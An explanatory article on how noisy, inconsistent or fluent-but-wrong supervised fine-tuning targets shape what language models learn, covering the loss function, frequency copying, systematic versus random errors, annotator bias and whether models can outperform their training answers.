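# How errors and inconsistencies in supervised fine-tuning data shape what a language model learns

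## What does a model learn from example answers?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in building an AI assistant. Developers take a language model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on prompts paired with example answers, until it answers the way the examples do. Each example answer is called a target completion, or target. Developers use SFT to teach a model to follow instructions, keep to a certain tone, refuse dangerous requests and work through problems in mathematics or code.

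Targets are often wrong. Some contain factual mistakes, some contradict one another, and some are made up but well written. The harm they do varies a great deal between experiments, and knowing exactly how training uses a target helps explain why.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the model's output at each step is 32,000 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. To produce a passage, software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

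In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this as density estimation, meaning that the model comes to approximate the probability distribution of the text. The model also picks up a lot of knowledge in the process. In Patel's example, a pretrained model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin".

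Continuing a text is different from answering a question, though. Given "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common in its training text. This example comes from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on the later stages of training. SFT corrects this behaviour while still training the model to predict the next token. It uses a smaller and more carefully chosen collection of text, in which an answer follows each question and special marker tokens show where the question ends and the answer begins. These collections can still be large. The RLHF Book suggests about a million prompts for a capable model, and *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system trained on about 5.27 million examples.

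### One training step

Suppose a training example has the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and the target "Canberra", and each city's name is a single token. Before the update, the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.3 and Sydney 0.6, with the remaining 0.1 spread over everything else. The training program looks up the probability of the target, 0.3, without having the model write an answer. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is 1.20. It would have been 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, and 4.61 at 0.01.

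Most targets run to many tokens. The program then goes through the target position by position, each time supplying the prompt and the target's own earlier tokens, and adds up the results:

loss = −Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

The sum runs over the tokens of the target. The probability of a whole answer is a product of many small numbers, and the logarithm is a convenient way to turn that product into a sum. Patel calculates that a nine-token sentence would have a probability of about 2.84 × 10⁻⁴¹ if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely at every step. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, give the prompt's tokens a weight of zero and each target token a weight of one, so the model learns to produce answers and not to predict what users will ask.

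The program then updates the weights based on how the loss changes with each token's raw score, which the model computes just before it outputs probabilities. According to *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026), the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the predicted probability minus the target probability. The target probability is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. For Canberra the slope is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, and for Sydney it is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The program changes the weights to move each score against its slope, so Canberra's score goes up and Sydney's goes down. Each step is small. The developers of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, set the peak step size in SFT at a thirtieth of its value in pretraining, according to the RLHF Book. Because the same weights serve every prompt,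 an update for one question can also shift the answers to others.

If the target in the data is "Sydney" instead, the program does the same thing as before. The loss is 0.51, and Sydney's score goes up while Canberra's goes down. The formula measures how probable the target's tokens are, not whether they are true, so a false target changes the weights by the same rule as a true one. Xie and colleagues point out that standard SFT in effect treats every token in the data as an "ideal and uniquely correct target".

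### Why the best fit copies the mixture of targets

Training on a single example for long enough would push the probability of its target towards 1. But a large data set may contain the same question many times with different answers. Suppose it has 100 examples of the question about Australia's capital, 80 with the answer Canberra and 20 with the answer Sydney. Let p be the model's probability for Canberra. By the slope rule, each Canberra example raises Canberra's score in proportion to 1 − p, and each Sydney example lowers it in proportion to p. The two effects cancel when 80 × (1 − p) = 20 × p, which gives p = 0.8.

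The average loss over the 100 examples leads to the same place:

| Probability of Canberra | Probability of Sydney | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

The loss is lowest, at about 0.50 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), when the model reproduces the error at exactly the rate at which it occurs in the data. A model that is 99 per cent sure of the right answer has a higher loss than one that splits its probability evenly.

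The same holds for any prompt and any number of different answers, because the average loss is always the sum of two parts. One is the entropy of the targets, which measures how varied they are and which training cannot change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between the distribution of targets and the model's own distribution. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. As Song and colleagues note, the SFT loss and this divergence differ only by a constant, so minimizing one minimizes the other. With enough data and a model large enough to fit it, the best fit copies the distribution of targets for each prompt. In the Canberra example, the remaining 0.50 nats are all entropy.

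Such a model's answer depends on how the software picks from the probabilities. If the software always picks the most likely answer, the model outputs Canberra every time, which is correct even though a fifth of its targets were wrong. This is one of several ways a model can do better than its examples. If the software instead samples answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, the model outputs Sydney one time in five.

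The copying result describes an ideal. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested fairly directly how close real training comes to it. They asked 12 models for single random numbers from a named distribution, which language models usually do badly because they keep returning to a few values. Fine-tuning the models with the ordinary loss on answers drawn from the correct distributions typically shrank the gap between their samples and the intended distribution by a factor of two to four, on types of distribution that were absent from the training data. So the models learned proportions from individual examples, but not perfectly, and only with a lot of repetition. Each of 1,988 prompts had 16 fresh draws in each of two passes through the data. Few real data sets repeat a prompt that often, so a model trained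 on them has to pool what it learns from similar prompts, and where there are few examples its probabilities may be some way from those in the data. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for a related reason, well-trained models will make certain errors even when every text in pretraining is correct.

A more everyday example comes from a Polish government project to build language models. In standard Polish, the line after the greeting in an e-mail begins with a lower-case letter, whereas in English it begins with a capital. Real Polish e-mails use both. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki et al., 2025) reports that early fine-tuned versions of the project's models alternated between the two conventions, and that fewer than 100 well-written e-mails in the SFT data were enough to stop this.

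SFT only raises the probability of answers that someone else has supplied, without scoring anything the model writes. Reinforcement learning, which often follows SFT, works on the model's own answers. A person, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### Where the targets come from

The model copies its target answers, so it matters where they come from. People may write answers from scratch or correct existing ones. Developers can also convert an older data set, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, by fitting each item into a question-and-answer template. Or they can prompt another language model to write the answers, which is known as distillation.

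Pęzik and colleagues published the proportions of their training set, which is unusual. Humans wrote 49 per cent of the examples (38,106), 44 per cent were converted from existing resources using templates, and 7 per cent had model-written answers. The team deliberately kept the model-written share low, partly because those answers carried English habits into Polish. They also capped the number of examples converted from any one resource, because templates produce repetitive text.

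Most developers have gone the other way. The first instruction data sets were converted from existing resources, according to *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023), a study of errors in such data. One of them, Super-Natural Instructions, contained 1,616 tasks. Alpaca followed, with 52,000 examples that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model. Writing examples by hand takes a lot of labour, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) observes, and automatic generation has been growing. Soon after the release of ChatGPT, 10,000 human-written examples could still produce a leading model, but large machine-written sets are now best for most tasks, according to the RLHF Book. In *Turing LLM Post-Training*, two other companies' models supplied the answers in mathematics and code. For some prompts, the developers also had their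 own model attempt ten answers and passed the incorrect ones to a stronger "teacher" model for correction.

It is hard to say how common each source is across the industry. Pęzik and colleagues surveyed models with downloadable weights and found that the vast majority were released without their instruction data.

### Random and systematic error

Each source introduces its own kinds of mistakes, which are collectively called label noise. A target is label noise if it differs from the answer the developer would endorse on careful review. One distinction among these mistakes matters more than their source for predicting what a model will learn.

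A random error does not recur in the same form across similar examples. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) deliberately introduced such errors into a set of questions and answers by replacing some correct answers with random ones from the same data. A question about a capital city might then have a date or a surname as its target answer, and the next such question would have something else.

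A systematic error recurs in the same form, so a model trained on the data learns it consistently. For example, many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and Canberra's tourist office, VisitCanberra, opens *11 things Americans might not know about Australia's capital* by correcting that mistake. Ten annotators who share the belief will all write the same wrong target. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) distinguishes systematic errors, which have a common cause, so that one repair fixes many of them, from random errors, which have no single cause. The guide is about mistakes that language software makes, but the distinction also applies to mistakes in targets.

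If the 20 wrong answers among the 100 targets are 20 different cities, the best fit gives each of those cities a probability of 0.01. Sampled answers are still wrong one time in five, and Canberra is still the most likely answer. When errors are in the majority, it matters whether they agree. If 60 of the 100 targets are Sydney, a model that always gives its most likely answer will answer Sydney and always be wrong. If the 60 errors are 60 different cities, Canberra keeps a probability of 0.4, no other city has more than 0.01, and a model that always gives its most likely answer is always right.

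That arithmetic describes an ideal fit. To test actual training, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, a model with 86 million parameters (weights) gave the correct solution 48.8 per cent, which is close to pure copying. When the errors were random, the figure was 59.0 per cent, even after adding up the probability of every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced. This advantage was modest, and smaller models did not show it in this test. A consistent false rule can still lose ground to the correct version, as happened with one that altered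 only the first multiplication in a problem.

These models had no earlier training, whereas a model entering SFT has usually been trained on many statements that Canberra is the capital. The loss is the same in both settings, however, and in these experiments it did not stop the models from learning a consistent falsehood that appeared more often than the truth. When 60 per cent of the data followed the false rule, Krestnikov's models assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72 per cent of comparisons. When 80 per cent did, the figure was 90 per cent.

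## How do polished but wrong answers get into the data, and what do they teach?

Krestnikov used a program to generate the wrong solutions in those experiments, so it was clear which ones were wrong. Errors in real instruction data are not labeled, and many wrong answers read as smoothly as the right ones. Weber-Genzel and colleagues inspected parts of three instruction data sets by hand, found clear errors in all of them and sorted the errors into six categories.

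| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | The target is wrong, empty, in the wrong form or off the task | The question offers options A to D, and the target is "1" |
| Factual knowledge and mathematics | The target contains a false fact or bad arithmetic, or will go out of date | The average of 10, 12 and 15 is 12.67 (it is 12.33) |
| Noise | Stray text has got into the example | The input field reads "No input required." |
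| Underspecified input | The prompt lacks something the task needs | Sort ten fruits into three categories, with no word on which categories |
| Model-modality mismatch | The task needs images, tables or web access, which a text-only model lacks | The prompt mentions 500 people's incomes without supplying them, and the target gives the mean as $50,000 |
| Formatting | The layout is corrupt | "I decide togotothe tidepool" |

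### Where the errors come from

When developers convert an older data set with a template, a single slip, such as swapping "yes" and "no", can affect a whole task. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that such errors often affected a large share of a task's examples, making them systematic. In Super-Natural Instructions, which was peer reviewed, targets changed between the first upload and the reviewed version in 455 of the 1,613 tasks the team examined. In 17 of those tasks, all the annotators agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples contained an error. Older answer keys can be wrong too. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, found incorrect and inconsistent keys in the questions they used for reinforcement learning.

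Errors enter model-written data in a different way. Alpaca's creators generated its data by repeatedly showing an OpenAI model a few sample tasks and asking it to write both a new task and the answer. Nothing in that step checked whether the answer was right or the task was possible.

In one Alpaca example, the task is to find the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. The target answer is 6.4, followed by the method (add the numbers and divide by how many there are) and the working (the sum is 34, and 34/5 = 6.4). The method and the addition are right, but 34 divided by 5 is 6.8, so changing two digits would make the whole answer correct. The SFT loss adds up over all the tokens in a target, so this example mostly reinforces correct text, but it also reinforces the wrong quotient. Because the result comes before the working, the division at the end repeats a figure the model has already written.

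Another prompt is a request to summarize a New York Times article, but it includes only a web address. The model that wrote the target could not open web pages, yet it gave the article a title, "The Rise of Artificial Intelligence", and described its contents. A similar prompt is a request for a tweet about an animal rescue in Thailand, but the input contains only the words "The article" in place of the text. The target is a tweet saying that rescuers have freed 63 bears from traffickers, although neither bears nor any number appears in the prompt.

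Such cases make up a good part of Alpaca's errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues took 300 Alpaca examples that were missing from a version volunteers had corrected, and compared each with a similar example from that version. They agreed that 146 were faulty. Just over half of these, 77, were noise. Another 42 lacked information the task needed or called for something a text-only model cannot handle, compared with 14 that had factual or arithmetical errors. This sample cannot be used to estimate Alpaca's overall error rate, because its examples were already under suspicion.

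The volunteers estimate that about 80 per cent of Alpaca's mathematics problems have wrong answers, according to their description of AlpacaDataCleaned on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. One target gives the median of 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9 as 5, when it is 4.5. Stanford took its public demonstration of the Alpaca model offline because of false answers, according to AI Business' *That Was Fast*, but left the data available for download.

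### Training on the errors

In an appendix, Weber-Genzel and colleagues report a small test of how such errors affect a model. They trained two versions of a three-billion-parameter model on 6,985 examples from 117 Super-Natural Instructions tasks. In one version's training data, 17 of the tasks kept their errors, which made about 8 per cent of the examples wrong. The other version's data had corrected examples for those tasks. They tested both versions on new tasks with RougeL, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The version trained on corrected data scored 35.9 per cent and the other 35.7. The version trained on the errors even answered correctly on examples where its training target had been wrong.

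T0, a model that other researchers had trained on a different collection of converted data sets, behaved differently. One of its training templates asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and a fault had left every target for that template empty. When the team prompted T0 with that wording, it always returned an empty answer.

The outcome plausibly depends on whether the training data also includes correct answers to counter the error. T0 had seen only empty targets for that wording, whereas the other test included a hundred more tasks besides the 17 bad ones. Neither result has much bearing on polished errors, though. Targets in Super-Natural Instructions average six words, against 44 in Alpaca, and one wrong figure in a well-written paragraph would barely change a score based on shared wording.

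### Why reviewers pass fluent errors

A wrong quotient at the end of a neatly written calculation is much harder to spot in a data set than an empty target. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used only expert annotators, and even they sometimes missed crucial details and changed their verdicts when they discussed the examples.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much an answer's tone affects human error checking. The researchers had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions to change the style, such as to respond authoritatively and persuasively or to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. Paid annotators then marked the errors in 1,500 answers and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300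 answers themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Factual error rate, annotators | Factual error rate, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of these three styles, the annotators reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which had the most by the researchers' count. The researchers' rates are rough because the 300 answers they checked were spread over five styles. That is about 60 answers per style, so a rate of 20 per cent means only about 12 errors. The researchers also acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. But their rate for authoritative answers differs from the annotators' by a factor of eleven, which small samples are unlikely to explain. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

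The annotators also worked fast. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes on a typical pair, while looking for seven kinds of error. Proper checking takes far longer. For *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), specialists in machine learning and finance took about 24 minutes per problem to solve machine-written problems themselves and then compare their answers with the supplied ones. At that pace, checking Alpaca's 52,000 examples would take 20,800 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, although many of the examples are much simpler.

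Developers often ask for a single overall rating instead of a list of errors, which makes factual mistakes even less visible. Hosking and colleagues had one group of annotators mark errors in 900 answers while another group rated the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Annotators' general impressions of an answer also affected which errors they marked. They reported more factual errors in an answer when it appeared under the wrong prompt, although its facts had not changed.

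Even in direct comparisons, people miss a fair number of planted errors. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested annotators on pairs of long answers, one of which contained one to three planted errors in names, numbers or dates. The annotators called a tie 18 per cent of the time. When they chose, they picked the answer without the planted errors in about 77 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

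Experts do better on some points but can still make the same mistake. The specialists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), who judged a system's answers to scholarly questions, were exacting about numbers, tables and mathematics, but only one in ten set out to check the citations. That is a weakness, since *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that citations, like fluent wording, can hide factual errors from evaluators. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a jury read legal judgments that language models had written for a Polish qualifying examination. The judgments looked formally correct to the jury at first, but on closer reading none was consistent and legally sound, and the models had cited statutes that do not exist.

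*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025, measured the effect of bad advice on doctors' diagnoses. The 44 doctors, who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Those with the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9 per cent on average, while those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may have arisen because the second group had fewer correct suggestions to use, not because the errors misled them.

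Fluent prose cannot fully explain this kind of trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms beside a category they believed an AI had suggested, with no persuasive text to support it. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. According to the review, assured language could plausibly add to this effect, but the studies it covers did not test that. Hosking and colleagues' result is evidence that it does, though among crowd workers.

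Reviewers can do better when they are shown which answers to check more closely. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in half the cases. Some also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on assessments by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

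### Style without knowledge

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, several groups fine-tuned smaller open models on its answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers from public sources, mainly about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

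Tests with known answers gave a very different result. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about the kinds of topics Wikipedia covers.

| Fine-tuning data | Score, 7 billion parameters | Score, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions, answered by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad conversations worsened the scores but changed the style almost at once. GPT-4 judged that 57 per cent of the original model's answers had an authoritative tone, compared with 99 per cent after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data and 98 per cent after 150 million. The imitation models also learned when to use a list. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original model did the same 13 per cent of the time, and the imitation model trained on the most data did so 81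 per cent of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt contained a list 83 per cent of the time.

Style may transfer so easily in SFT because tone and layout are much the same in every example, so thousands of small updates push the weights in the same direction. A particular singer's name may appear in only one example, or in none. Gudibande and colleagues point out that the imitation data were perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining data, and they think a model's knowledge comes mainly from pretraining.

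The scores may have fallen even if the models didn't forget any facts. The test counts an answer as correct only when it matches the reference exactly, so a model that tends to give long explanations may be marked wrong even when it has learned the right name. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between conversational training and the tests. The gain from the 6,000 short questions may also come partly from learning the expected form of answer. Still, the crowd workers' ratings did not reveal that factual accuracy had failed to improve.

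The models date from 2023, and the title's "false promise" is too sweeping a description of distillation today. Gudibande and colleagues thought imitation would need stronger base models or far larger and more varied data, and developers have since had both. Turing LLM, which learned mathematics and code partly from other companies' models, had about 60 times as many training examples as Gudibande and colleagues used. The RLHF Book's preference for machine-written data suggests that distillation is now a common way to teach models skills as well as tone.

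Even so, current models can sound right while missing the substance. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers there analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and tested replies drafted by Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models. The drafts often missed the clinical context and needed editing. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," Sarah Preum of Dartmouth said in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). Fine-tuning data may not be the cause, since a model can't use a patient's history that it hasn't been given.

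### What a polished error teaches

A polished error can teach a model a false fact, a confident manner, or a habit of answering without grounds. Correcting one of these can leave the others in place. Suppose an editor looked up a real rescue in Thailand and replaced the 63 bears in the tweet with the true number of animals. The tweet would be accurate, but it would still train the model to write about an article it had not received. Adding "reportedly" would soften the tone but would not change the habit. Only a target response that asks for the missing article would remove it, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that a model should ask.

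The false fact is the narrowest of these lessons. Users are unlikely to ask a model for the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 again, and if the other wrong means in Alpaca are wrong in different ways, they act much like random errors. A popular misconception, like the one about Sydney, is more dangerous. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under the model's training data, so the training objective rewards it.

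Correct and incorrect targets are both written confidently, so deleting the incorrect ones would hardly change the tone of the data. Confidence does harm only when the answer is wrong, because it removes the hesitation that might have made a reader check. It may also increase if developers train on people's ratings. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and rated quality, although they could not tell which caused which.

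Answering without grounds is the easiest of the three to overlook. In the examples of the rescued bears, the newspaper article and the mean income of $50,000, the prompt lacks the material that the task depends on, and the target supplies an answer anyway. This is a systematic error, but a reviewer who compared the examples' content would take them for random errors because they have no facts in common. Correct answers can teach the same pattern if they contain facts that the model does not know.

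Neither Weber-Genzel and colleagues nor Gudibande and colleagues tested separately how strongly a model picks up this habit from invented summaries, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Ordinary quality control may well favour the habit. Most of the specialists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* preferred an admission of limits to an unreliable attempt, and one described a good answer as "I don't have enough information to answer that question." But Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers marked answers down for refusal more than for anything else. A developer who kept only the highest-rated targets could therefore keep the summary with the 63 bears and discard the request for the article.

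## Can a model become better than the answers it was trained on?

If SFT trains a model to copy its targets, then the skill of whoever wrote them would seem to limit how good the model can get. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved an exact version of this claim in *Transcendence*, for a setting where several experts answer the same kinds of question and a randomly chosen expert supplies each target. Given unlimited data, the best fit is the average of the experts' answer distributions. A model that samples its answers from this average earns the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's score. For example, if three experts are right 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the time, the model is right 70 per cent of the time.

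The proof holds only if the software samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, the model fits the data perfectly, and the targets are the model's only source of information. Real training rarely meets any of these conditions exactly, so a model can end up better than its best teacher or worse than the average one.

### When errors cancel

Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, and this rises to 83.7 per cent with five annotators.

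This gain depends on annotators making their errors independently. If all three give the same wrong answers to 30 per cent of the questions, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, and adding annotators with the same misconceptions would not help. If annotators share a misconception about 10 per cent of the questions and err independently on the rest, adding more of them pushes the majority's accuracy towards 90 per cent but never past it. Voting also lowers accuracy when annotators are usually wrong. If three independent annotators are each right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time.

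A fine-tuned model can do something like voting even when each question has only one training answer, because it pools what it learns from similar questions. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) simulated three annotators who each labelled a separate part of a set of multiple-choice questions. One gave the right answer 90 per cent of the time and the other two 10 per cent, choosing at random among the wrong options otherwise. If the three parts were equal in size, about 37 per cent of the labels were right. The researchers fine-tuned versions of the language model Flan-T5, the largest with 780 million parameters, on these labels and on correct ones.

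| Question set | Options per question | Accuracy after training on flawed labels | Accuracy after training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiddleSense | 5 | 50.4% | 67.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 61.4% | 71.6% |
| PIQA | 2 | 26.3% | 77.8% |

With four or five options, the model did much better than its labels. The wrong labels were spread over several options, so the right one was still the most common. With two options, the model did worse than its labels, because every wrong label fell on the same option, which then outnumbered the right one by almost two to one. The spread of wrong labels probably doesn't fully explain the good results, since Flan-T5 may already have known some of the answers.

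Taking an explicit majority vote on labels can also discard useful information. Ghiasvand and colleagues pooled real crowd workers' judgments of whether Wikipedia comments were toxic, using the 150 most reliable workers and the 150 least reliable. A 250-million-parameter model trained on the majority labels scored 66.6 per cent, while one trained on every individual label scored 70.8 per cent. Their method, which estimates each worker's reliability during training, reached 73.1 per cent. It requires a record of who gave each label, but not of which labels are correct.

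### The price of random noise

In a classic result of learning theory, Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, showed that a learner can recover a correct yes-or-no rule from labels that are often wrong. In their model, each label flips independently with the same probability e, which is below one half. Suppose a candidate rule gives the wrong answer in a share d of cases. It disagrees with a noisy label either when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. The expected rate of disagreement is

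d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e)

For the correct rule, d is zero and the rate is e. Every other rule has a higher rate, so with enough data the rule that disagrees least is the correct one, or very close to it. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes this as preserving the order of the candidate rules.

But noise makes the differences between rules smaller. When all the labels are correct, a rule that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases disagrees with 10 per cent of the labels, and the correct rule disagrees with none. When 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, the two rules disagree with 42 and 40 per cent of them. The gap is a fifth of its former size, and detecting it takes about 25 times as many examples, because chance variation in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. In general, when a fraction e of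 the labels is wrong, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², which appears in the bound in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019).

| Labels that are wrong | Size of the gap compared with clean data | Data needed compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
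| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

A better algorithm cannot, in general, avoid the need for these extra examples. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the number of examples needed grows by the same factor even for a learner with access to quantum versions of the examples.

When labelling errors favour one answer, training needs a correction as well as more data. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues studied labels that flip at different rates depending on the true answer. Suppose annotators miss 40 per cent of the true "yes" cases but never mislabel a "no". An item with a 70 per cent chance of being a "yes" is then labelled "yes" only 42 per cent of the time, so a model that follows the more common label answers "no". It answers "yes" only when the true chance is above 83 per cent. The researchers reweight the loss to undo this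 shift. On artificial data, their methods were over 88 per cent accurate with 40 per cent of the labels corrupted.

When the error rate varies from item to item, extra data may not help. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of item, both of which should get a "yes". The rarer kind makes up 10 per cent of the data and has the wrong label 60 per cent of the time. The common kind has the wrong label 48 per cent of the time. The correct rule therefore disagrees with 49.2 per cent of all labels, which is still less than half, but a false rule that answers "no" for the rarer kind disagrees with only 47.2 per cent. A learner that minimizes disagreement will choose the false rule, and a larger sample makes this more certain.

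Free-text answers violate most of the assumptions behind the table. Errors cluster around hard questions and shared misconceptions. The theory allows for wrong labels but assumes sound questions, whereas some Alpaca prompts lacked the article they referred to. A written answer can also be partly right, like the calculation with a correct method and a wrong quotient, and there are many ways to phrase a correct one. The limit of one half doesn't apply, because wrong answers can be spread across many alternatives, like the 60 different cities in the Canberra example.

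The learner is different too. Angluin and Laird's learner picks the best rule from a fixed set that includes the correct one, whereas SFT makes small changes to a model that already contains a lot of knowledge. The factors of 2.8 and 25 therefore don't predict how much SFT data a developer needs. The warning about errors that depend on the question does seem to carry over. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that earlier researchers found that BERT, an older language model, performed well despite artificial label errors but did much worse with realistic ones.

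### Chess players who outplay their teachers

Zhang and colleagues used chess to test whether a model can outperform the players it learned from. They trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the next character in written records of human games from Lichess, a free chess site. The training text contained no board positions, rules or player ratings. Separate models learned from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths.

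The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but only when the software almost always picked the most probable continuation. A setting called temperature controls this. The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, probabilities of 0.8 for Canberra and 0.2 for Sydney stay the same. At 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and near zero the probability of Canberra is almost 1. Zhang and colleagues got their best results at 0.001.

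Low temperature works like a majority vote among the players in the data. Weak players often play sensibly for a while and then blunder, but they don't all blunder in the same way, so the good move may still be the most common one. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000-limit model's average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent. The average gain was small, but in some positions it was more than five percentage points, and the researchers think these critical positions explain most of the improvement.

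They also prove that a model trained on the answers of experts with different strengths can outperform each of them. Suppose three specialists, in chemistry, history and law, answer four-option questions perfectly in their own field and guess in the other two. On an equal mix of questions, each is right half the time. A model that fits their pooled answers gives the right option a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.17. Sampling from those probabilities gives 50 per cent accuracy, which matches the ceiling, but always picking the most likely option gives 100 per cent.

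The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does so. Stronger players' remaining errors may come from things they all fail to see, and a vote can't correct those errors. The moves in the data did become less varied as the rating limit rose, which fits this explanation. However, the comparison uses only three data sets, and variety was measured only in positions that occurred often, which leaves out most of the middle game.

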